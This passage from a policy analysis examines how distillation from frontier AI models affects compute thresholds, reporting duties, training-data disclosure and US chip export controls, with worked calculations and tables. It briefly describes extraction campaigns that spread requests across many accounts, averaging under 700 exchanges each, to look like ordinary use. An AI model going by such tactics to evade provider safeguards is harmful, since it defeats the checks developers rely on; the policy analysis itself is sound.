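| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | 10²⁶ | None for the safety rules | Outside the safety rules |
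| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 text | Replaced | 10²⁶, and $100 million of compute | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Could be covered if distilled from a frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended | From January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Not covered |
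| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending for the heavier duties | Not covered |

### Two kinds of erosion

A fixed threshold would lose its grip on a given capability even if nobody distilled anything. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed each year, by somewhere between threefold and sixtyfold in the estimates that Barnett collected. If the yearly factor is g, the reduction after t years is gᵗ. Distillation instead gives a follower a one-off discount, d, on reaching a level that some teacher model has already reached. The discount is worth as much as

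t = ln d ÷ ln g

years of algorithmic progress. With d = 5 and g = 3, this comes to about a year and a half. With g = 60, it is less than five months.

The table shows how long it would be before a developer could produce, with 10²⁵ FLOP, a dangerous capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Efficiency improves 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Without distillation | 25 months | 7 months |
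| With a five-fold discount | 8 months | 2 months |

In both columns, distillation removes about 70% of the wait. Over longer periods, algorithmic progress matters more because it compounds. At the slower rate, it reduces the necessary compute 27-fold in three years and 243-fold in five, while the reduction from distillation stays fivefold. Multiplying the two reductions probably overstates their combined effect, since newer models often learn from older ones and estimates of algorithmic progress may already include some of that benefit.

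Distillation also has little effect on the first appearance of a capability, because the first model at each new level has no equally capable teacher and usually comes from a leading developer that trains well above the threshold. Better algorithms can eventually bring even that first model below the threshold. Barnett lists continued algorithmic progress among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse, and writes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments can reduce the compute that distillation saves by making teacher models harder to access, although trailing developers would keep the answers they had already collected and any weights they had downloaded.

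Both kinds of erosion are reasons to lower a threshold. Barnett argues that governments would have to lower a limit on training once developers could build dangerous models beneath it. Yet Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues want to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, and review it periodically. A regulator might want a higher threshold because the number of models above any fixed one is expected to grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports only a handful of models above 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2026, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

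These recommendations serve different purposes. A law for monitoring the few leading developers should raise its threshold as training runs grow, while a law for supervising a particular capability should lower its threshold as that capability requires less compute. A single number can't do both, but the FRONTIER Act tries to use one that way. It would require the regulator to set thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms, but would let the regulator only raise them, not lower them. If distillation or better algorithms made a smaller training run dangerous, Congress would have to change the law.

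### Thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and the best-known critic of compute thresholds, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She says policymakers who rely on it overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concludes that thresholds in their current form will probably fail to reduce risk, and recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

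Pistillo and Villalobos are more sympathetic to compute thresholds. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), they warn that developers could stay below a threshold by using techniques that preserve or improve a model's capabilities with less training compute, such as fine-tuning and reusing existing models. They want lawmakers to close these loopholes and keep the thresholds.

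The usual reply to such criticism is Heim and Koessler's point that a threshold is only a first filter that regulators use to choose which models to examine more closely. This is a good answer when the filter catches harmless models. In the EU, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can present benchmark results and technical details to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason for exemption, because the model would still pose the risk that those measures address.

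The reply is much weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model, because nobody then examines that model more closely. Hooker's criticism is therefore more convincing for followers than for leaders. Regulators need a second way to find the models that the filter misses. The EU can designate such models, but the American state laws provide no second way. Even so, regulators can learn from tests of a leading model what to look for in the followers' models some months later, whether or not those models exceed the threshold.

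### Rules based on size or spending

When California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. These are sensible criteria for any alternative to a compute threshold. Measures of a developer's size do well on all three, especially for public companies, which already publish audited revenue.

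The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The heaviest duties, including assessment by a licensed outside body, apply above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. But these tests, like the revenue tests in California and New York, apply only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold, so they cannot bring in a follower that stayed below it.

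A law could instead use company size alone. It would then cover a company like Alibaba, whose revenue is far above any of these limits, even if every model it released were a student trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers could not escape such a law by changing their training methods. The bill's definition of spending is also broader than training compute and would probably include payments for a teacher's answers, but these would add little toward the $1 billion limit. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million.

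A company's size shows how well it can afford to comply and is a reasonable guide to whether it can build the most advanced models, but a poor guide to whether it can copy them. A small company that fine-tunes a strong open-weight model into a good hacking tool would fall outside any test designed for large companies, and lowering the limits enough to include it would also bring in thousands of ordinary businesses. A size test is therefore a good way to cover the largest companies that copy advanced models, but the law should apply to any company that meets either the size test or the compute threshold. None of the American texts provides for this.

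### Clauses that name distillation

New York's original clause shows how hard it is to write distillation into a law. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Training a student to imitate a teacher's reasoning traces would usually qualify. Using the teacher to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning probably would not, because that is not supervised learning. A student as large as its teacher would also be excluded, and a follower may not know how large a hosted teacher is. The teacher itself had to have passed the 10²⁶ threshold, so the clause left out most cases where a student learns from a model that was itself distilled.

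The cost limit would have excluded many more student models. The act based compute costs on average US cloud prices. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its 32-billion-parameter student would have cost about $2,000 at that rate. Even with the base model's pretraining, the total would be just under $4 million.

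A distilled model above the limit would not necessarily have brought any duties either, because they applied only to a "large developer" that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. A follower whose only frontier models were distilled ones costing $6 million each would have had to train 17 of them before the duties applied. The clause would mainly have covered the leading developers' own smaller models, such as mini versions of a flagship. That would have been useful, since millions of people use such models and their developers have complete records of how they made them.

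Drafters could fix most of these defects by including every use of a teacher model's output and removing the cost and size limits. The clause would then cover the Shanghai researchers' small bilingual project as well as Moonshot's flagship models. Applying it would also require proof of where a model's training data came from. CNAS could not separate the effect of distillation from other causes even for the best-known Chinese models, and a regulator would struggle to do so for a developer that had bought its data from a vendor. A duty to disclose teacher models would be easier to enforce than a special threshold for student models, but developers who had broken a provider's terms would have a strong reason to omit that provider.

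### Testing capabilities

Regulators can test a model for dangerous skills without knowing how it acquired them. For example, a student model that has learned to break into networks will fail a hacking test regardless of how much compute its training used. AISI and CAISI already run such tests on open-weight models from China without the developers' records. The AI Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators to its criteria, so the EU could rely more on tests without new legislation.

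Tests meet California's criteria less well than compute does. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, but can only forecast its test results. Tests are also more complicated, and developers may improve their scores on public questions without improving the model as much elsewhere. A law that relied on tests alone would still need a filter to select which of the many models released each year to test. An official could make that choice instead. Crowell & Moring note that a federal executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency define which models it covers. The director can easily include a distilled model, but developers will find it hard to predict whether the order will apply.

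A better filter would combine several signs that a model deserves testing. These could include high training compute, the developer's size, wide use, or public benchmark scores close to those of a model already known to be dangerous. Benchmark scores would identify many distilled models with little effort, because followers usually advertise them. Regulators would then test the selected models for specific dangerous skills against a fixed standard, so a follower would not be exempt for being a few months behind the frontier.

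A regulator can calculate a large training run's total compute in advance, but often cannot test a follower's model until the developer releases it. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model is designated for its capabilities takes on the extra duties only when the Commission informs it of the decision. If the model is open-weight, the Commission can then require the provider to assess the risks and report serious incidents, but it cannot recall copies people already downloaded.

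## Reporting of training runs and computing clusters

If a developer must report a model before or during training, a government can learn of it months before outsiders can test it. For a distilled model, the amount of warning depends on what triggers a report and what the report must include.

### What developers report

Executive Order 14110 directed the US Department of Commerce to collect information from AI companies, and in September 2024 the department proposed a detailed rule for such reports in the Federal Register (2024). The rule covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and was triggered by either a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or a cluster of fast-connected machines with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips). At half its peak speed, such a cluster would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days.

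Each quarter, companies would have told the department about any activity that met a trigger or would meet one within six months. Officials would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposed rule required these questions to cover what the company was training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model had performed in safety tests, including any tests of whether it could help with biological weapons or with finding software flaws. After its first report, a company would have had to file every quarter until it had gone seven quarters in a row with nothing to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final.

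The order also directed Commerce to propose a rule that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers for a training run above 10²⁶ operations. At a minimum, each report would have had to identify the customer and disclose the run's existence.

The EU's notification duty is in force. According to the AI Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines tell providers to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts, so they can notify the Commission before the model exists. The notification contains the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to produce it. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and can designate a model as one if its provider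 failed to notify the Commission. The Act has no equivalent duty to report computing clusters.

### Tracing a distilled model

Suppose a Chinese developer plans to sell a new model in Europe. The model uses 100 billion parameters per token, and the developer pretrains it on 30 trillion tokens. The developer then collects 400 billion tokens of answers from an American company's hosted model (the teacher), keeps the best tenth, and fine-tunes its own model on that tenth in two passes. Reinforcement learning takes another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table applies both systems to this project, as if the US rule had taken effect. It assumes the teacher also uses 100 billion parameters per token, is on sale in Europe, and took as much compute to train as Grok 4.

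| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Who holds the records | US rule | EU notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10²⁶ | Teacher's developer | Reported | Reported |
| Generating the answers | 8 × 10²² | Teacher's provider | Not reported | Hidden in the student's total |
| Pretraining the student | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Student's developer, and any cloud company it uses | Not reported | Reported |
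| Fine-tuning on the answers | 5 × 10²² | Same | Not reported | Hidden in the student's total |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 × 10²⁴ | Same | Not reported | Hidden in the student's total |

The US government would have learned a lot about the teacher but nothing about the student. The student's developer is foreign, but an American company could have done the same project without reporting it, because the student's training stays well below 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for reporting clusters would not have helped either, because 20,000 H100s, a fifth of that threshold, could do the pretraining in about three weeks.

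The Commission would receive a figure of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the student. Generating the answers and fine-tuning on them make up about half a percent of this, too little to change the rounded figure. The Commission would know that a large model was coming, but not that it had learned from another one. The guidelines advise providers to describe their training techniques and data, but only when they argue that their model poses no systemic risk. A developer that fine-tuned a smaller published model, as DeepSeek did to make R1's students, might not have to notify the Commission at all.

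The teacher's provider has the most useful records, because it can see the prompts, the accounts and the payments. Neither system requires it to report suspicious patterns. The US rule let officials ask about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", so they could have asked a leading developer about attempts to copy its models, but only if they had thought to do so. If the teacher were an open-weight model, the follower could run it on its own chips, and no provider would have a record.

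Cloud companies know less about the project. As Ansari explains, they already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and other business purposes, and researchers have used such measurements to identify AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. These measurements could not show that a model was learning from another model, because fine-tuning on a model's answers takes the same arithmetic as fine-tuning on human-written text.

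Cloud records could still help find the pretraining. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations corresponds to 56 million chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed. The student's pretraining would take about 10 million chip-hours, enough to set off a warning at a tenth of the threshold. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its 32-billion-parameter student would have taken about 1,100 chip-hours, too few for any practical warning level to catch. Developers can also spread training over many small sites, so no single company's records show all of it.

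### Disclosing teachers and synthetic data

The EU already requires many developers to name their teacher models. Providers, including those of open-source models, must publish a summary of training content by the time the model goes on the market, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A provider that used another model to generate training data, or to give feedback during reinforcement learning, must name that model if it is on the market and link to its summary where one exists. If every developer complied, a reader could follow a chain of distilled models back to the first teacher.

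The form leaves out some important information, however. Providers need not report using a model to clean or enrich data, which Lambert believes is the most common kind of distillation. They also need not state how much material came from each teacher. They report the total size of their training text as one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A company that bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, could apparently list them as a private dataset and describe them only in general terms. DeepSeek would probably not count as the provider of R1's student, so it would not have to publish a summary for that model.

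Compliance was poor at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, after what it describes as an exhaustive search. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the form appeared. The European Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

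Fines may get more developers to publish summaries, but they are less likely to make developers report honestly. If a company trained on a model's outputs in breach of the provider's terms and left that model out of its summary, the Commission would have little chance of noticing without evidence from the provider.

Developers also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, distinguishes between disclosure to the public, to the government and to an outside auditor bound to secrecy. Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers training recipes and full datasets more commercially sensitive than safety test results. She adds that spies can already target this information at the companies, which should be considered when weighing the risk of disclosure.

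The name of a teacher model reveals little about a training recipe, so publishing it should do little commercial harm. The amount of data taken from the teacher and the stage of training that used it reveal more, and would be better disclosed to a regulator in confidence. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly provides for this. Its documentation form, in the version that Dastra reproduces, covers the "models and methods used to generate synthetic data". But according to the code's text in *AI Act Documents*, signatories hand over this documentation only when the Commission's AI Office requests it, so the office would first need a reason to ask about a particular model.

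### Reports of suspected extraction

The teacher's provider could supply that reason. American companies mostly choose when to disclose attempts to copy their models. In September, after GLM-5.3 had come out, Anthropic published its findings on Zhipu's June and July campaign. It may have told officials privately before then. A duty to report promptly would have given CAISI, the US government's testing centre, about a month to prepare tests for the skills Zhipu was collecting.

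Such a duty would need a definition of large-scale extraction. Counting each account's requests would not work, because the campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily make. Providers would first have to judge which accounts belonged together. If they then had to report any group with over a million exchanges, they would catch the campaigns that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, but miss Xiaomi's campaign, DeepSeek's earlier one and any project as small as the one in Shanghai. The duty would therefore be much better at revealing attempts to copy a leading model's general abilities than attempts to acquire one dangerous skill.

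Toner warns that many measures against distillation are likely to also flag legitimate customers. Being reported by mistake harms a customer less than losing its account, but it still gives the government information about a business that has done nothing wrong. She also worries that rules aimed only at distillation could divert effort from detecting worse misuse, such as cyberattacks. A single duty covering extraction and other serious misuse would reduce this risk.

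As a more modest step, Congress is considering a bill that would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance could supply a shared definition of extraction, but companies would still need a legal duty or a strong incentive to report it.

### Reporting by developer

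Another option is to lower the compute threshold for reporting to include fine-tuning. But a threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek's $2,000 fine-tuning run would also cover many university projects and small businesses.

It would be more practical to decide which developers must report, and then have them report all their important models, however little compute each one took. Commerce's rule partly did this. A large training run or computing cluster made a company subject to the rule, and officials could then ask about any "dual-use foundation model" it was developing. The definition required broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and potentially dangerous abilities, but no minimum amount of training compute, so a dangerous student model the size of DeepSeek's could have qualified. A new rule could also cover companies based on their revenue or their total compute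 across all projects, which would include followers that never reached either of the original thresholds.

The burden would probably be small for companies of this size. Commerce estimated that its rule would apply to no more than 15 companies and take 5,000 hours of work a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Reporting every important model would take longer, but even ten times as much work would cost little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars such a company spends on training.

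Two American proposals from 2026 would also give the government information that compute figures can't provide. A House bill would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Such reports would be closer to what officials need to know, but a follower would be exempt if the bill's definition of a frontier developer left it out. Under a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). If this included other companies' models, developers would have to report teachers and graders as well as their own AI research assistants.

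American reporting rules have little effect on developers in China, where all six companies that US agencies accused of distillation in September are based. Commerce's rule applied only to people in the United States, its citizens and permanent residents abroad, and organisations formed under its laws. The EU's duties apply to foreign developers only if they offer their models in Europe. The US government could still learn about part of a Chinese developer's work from the American companies that sell it answers or rent it chips. The government would lose that source if the developer used open-weight teacher models and its own hardware.

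## Export controls on AI chips

American reporting rules barely apply to developers in China, but most of those developers train on chips that American companies design. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, and since November 2026 it has also limited how many of them Chinese companies can rent abroad. The aim is to slow Chinese developers by making compute scarce. Distillation makes the controls less effective if it lets these developers do more with the compute they have.

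### From buying chips to renting them

The original controls covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history from the Washington think tank CSIS, faults the rule for relying too much on connection speed and for underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The controls on manufacturing equipment aimed to hold Chinese manufacturers at 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese company SMIC.

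In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed. The bureau, which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, now relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in those operations. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers as 989 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The H800 has the same TPP, and both chips are far above the 2023 rule's main limit of 4,800.

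CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that a further update in December 2024 added 140 organisations to the Entity List, whose members need a licence to buy American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) later loosened the controls. Officials now consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing them. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to half the number that US customers receive, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

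None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in Malaysia that Nvidia could not sell it in China. The Information reported that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to the development of Kimi K3 (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). After K3 came out, a US agency began mapping these rentals (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The House of Representatives had already passed a bill in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls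 Compliance Programs*), but it has not become law.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre if the shipper knows the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries count as part of their parent company, so the requirement also applies when a Chinese developer rents through a Singaporean subsidiary. The rule still does not treat renting itself as an export. Officials will consider licence applications case by case.

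"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement still applies after the chips are sold. If an operator bought chips for European customers and later wants to rent more than the limit to Chinese customers, it needs a licence to do so. Data centres already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

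The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. A company with a large recommender system could be tempted to use some of its chips for training. Inspectors can count chips, but to catch this they would have to know what the chips are running.

A separate part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research company SemiAnalysis, cites reports of immediate effects: Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks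 had put related loans on hold.

The rule also formally removes most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Deleting the export category for model weights makes almost no difference to distillation, because a follower that queries a hosted model receives text, not weights. The category would have mattered more for transferring a model to computers abroad.

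### What the limit allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 758 of them reach the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 333 reach it. Cornelißen reports nearly the same figures, about 750 and 330.

The type of chip hardly matters for training. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, on any combination of chips that reaches the limit. Training rarely uses a chip's full speed. At 40% utilisation, 90 days of training comes to

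0.4 × (7.5 × 10¹⁷) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table shows how long various training runs would take at this rate.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1 | 2 × 10²¹ | Under 2 hours |
| Pretraining that student's base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
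| Any model at the EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Pretraining a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, on 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 23 months |
| Any model at California's threshold | 10²⁶ | Nearly 11 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

DeepSeek's records support the estimate for R1. They imply roughly 3 million chip-hours, or five to six months on 758 chips of the same speed. In principle, a developer could train faster by using 8-bit numbers, because an H100 then performs twice as many operations a second with no change in its TPP. But DeepSeek did much of its training in 8 bits, and its chip-hours still imply an average speed of just under 40% of the chips' 16-bit speed.

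The limit is therefore low enough to keep a developer from training a frontier model at a single overseas data centre without a licence. A developer could still train a model like R1, which was close to the frontier in January 2025, but only by using all the chips for five months on a single training run. Experiments usually take more compute than the final run, as Epoch AI found at leading companies and at MiniMax and Zhipu.

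The export-control limit is far too high to prevent fine-tuning. A single server with eight H100s could fine-tune DeepSeek's student model in about a week. A developer that wants only one dangerous skill and starts from a downloaded base model may therefore need so few chips that no plausible export control would stop it.

The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, not to a company's total rentals, so a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Training one model across all ten would probably make them "linked", since Morrison Foerster defines linked data centres as those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Small experiments and fine-tuning runs would be easier to divide among separate data centres. However, a data centre may have to count its Chinese customers together, so that each would get only part of the 758. The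 bureau's explanation refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, and Morrison Foerster advises clients to comment on how the counting works before the rule becomes final.

Chinese developers can also get computing power in ways the limit does not cover. They can buy H200s under licence, use Chinese chips or legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Smuggling may matter more than any of these. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for a 20,000-chip cluster, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, so the smuggled chips would amount to about 1,500 times the limit. The public evidence for the estimate is suggestive. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records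 as exports to China, as one would expect if the servers travel through other countries. The trade figures also include ordinary servers, but units from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many are AI servers.

### Substitutes or complements

If distillation reduces a developer's need for chips, it is a substitute for them and weakens export controls, because a developer that loses chips can query American models more. If distillation is more useful to a developer that has more chips, it is a complement, and a shortage of chips also limits what the developer can gain from it.

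The substitute account is strongest on data generation. When Claude or GPT writes a follower's training examples, it runs on chips in its provider's data centres. If each exchange took 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is Lambert's figure, and the teacher used 100 billion parameters per token, the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba took roughly 3 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP. At the low utilisation typical of generating text, say 10%, an overseas data centre at the limit would need six weeks to four months to write that many answers, and it would first need a model good enough to write them. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, in which case Anthropic's chips were serving those customers as well.

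A follower can also save on experiments. If a teacher model can produce a working solution to a type of problem, the follower does not need to try a dozen ways of getting its own model to solve it. The follower can also use the teacher model to help with its research. How much this saves is unclear. Some of the savings come from knowing what is possible rather than from distillation. For example, several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, in some cases with several times less training compute. But MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed most of the need for experiments.

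One view is that distillation complements chips rather than replacing them, because a follower still needs chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving customers. In February 2026, Anthropic used this reasoning to argue that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, since a shortage of chips limits "both direct model training and the scale of illicit distillation". Anthropic also said that outsiders who did not know about the distillation campaigns had wrongly taken Chinese progress as proof that the controls were failing.

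The argument about chips is sound for a developer that wants a broadly capable model, but Anthropic overstates it by saying that the extraction itself requires advanced chips. Collecting a model's answers requires accounts and money, and fine-tuning on them takes a small fraction of the chips that pretraining does. Anthropic's point about Chinese progress holds only if distillation contributed a great deal to that progress, which nobody has measured. Anthropic also competes with the companies that the controls would slow.

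The simplified formula for the lag, based on Pilz and colleagues' work, helps to separate the two accounts. If distillation reduces the compute that a follower needs by a factor of d, the formula becomes

lag in years = ln(k ÷ d) ÷ ln(g × h)

where k is again the leader's advantage in compute, and g and h are the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and in the follower's compute. Suppose that efficiency triples each year, compute grows five-fold, and tighter controls double the compute gap from 6 to 12. Without distillation, the lag grows from 8 months to 11. With a five-fold saving, it grows from about 1 month to 4. The controls add three months in both cases, because distillation shortens the lag by a fixed amount and doubling the gap lengthens it by a fixed amount. On these assumptions, distillation offsets the controls without making them any less effective at the margin.

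However, a follower cannot trail by only a month, because it can't start learning from the leader's model until that model is released. If the work then takes at least three months, tighter controls lengthen the lag by only one month, from three to four. In that case, distillation weakens the controls. This is more likely when the gap in compute is small or the saving from distillation is large, so the controls have more effect when they produce a wide gap.

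### Efficiency and Chinese chips

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient and given China a reason to build its own chips. If they are right, the controls could eventually undermine themselves, with or without distillation.

Export controls may encourage Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. Epoch AI observes that developers with little compute have more reason to try risky designs that save it, and gives DeepSeek's innovations as examples. On 23 November 2026 Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. But developers need compute to test whether an efficient design works at scale, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty, produced most of the major advances. Chinese companies also tend to publish their methods,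 so the leaders can adopt whatever works and apply it to far more chips. Efficiency gains that the controls encourage may therefore reduce the compute that anyone needs to reach dangerous capabilities, without bringing Chinese developers much closer to the frontier.

The best-known critic on domestic chips is Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has an interest in selling to China. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50%. Blablová and Rahman doubted that Chinese chips could fill the gap soon. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, most of them weakened versions. Fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, against 90% at TSMC. Blablová and Rahman also noted that the Chinese government had identified hardware as a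 national weakness in a 2017 plan, five years before the controls, so China would probably have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, though perhaps with less urgency.

Chinese production has grown since then, and its growth from here could decide whether the controls succeed. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared the computing capacity installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, under two American policies. The permissive one lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers. The strict one enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Strict enforcement would widen the gap in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. These are its estimates for 2030:

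| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 5-fold gap | 3-fold gap |
| Strict | 17-fold gap | 5-fold gap |

For any given rate of Chinese production, strict controls leave a wider gap, but critics argue that the controls themselves affect that rate. If strict controls made production grow quickly instead of slowly, the gap in 2030 would be 5-fold under either policy, and strict controls would have widened it for only a few years. Those years could still be decisive if, as Anthropic and others believe, AI will soon speed up its own development enough to make a temporary lead permanent. Rhodium treats this as the main disagreement between the two camps. A wider gap in 2027 is useful to a government that only wants time to prepare defences, whatever happens by 2030.

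### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

By late 2026, two Chinese developers faced both stronger defences against distillation and tighter limits on chips. A Reuters report of 26 November, published by The Business times in Singapore as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), is the closest thing to a test of how much each constraint matters.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said the release was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but this person said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

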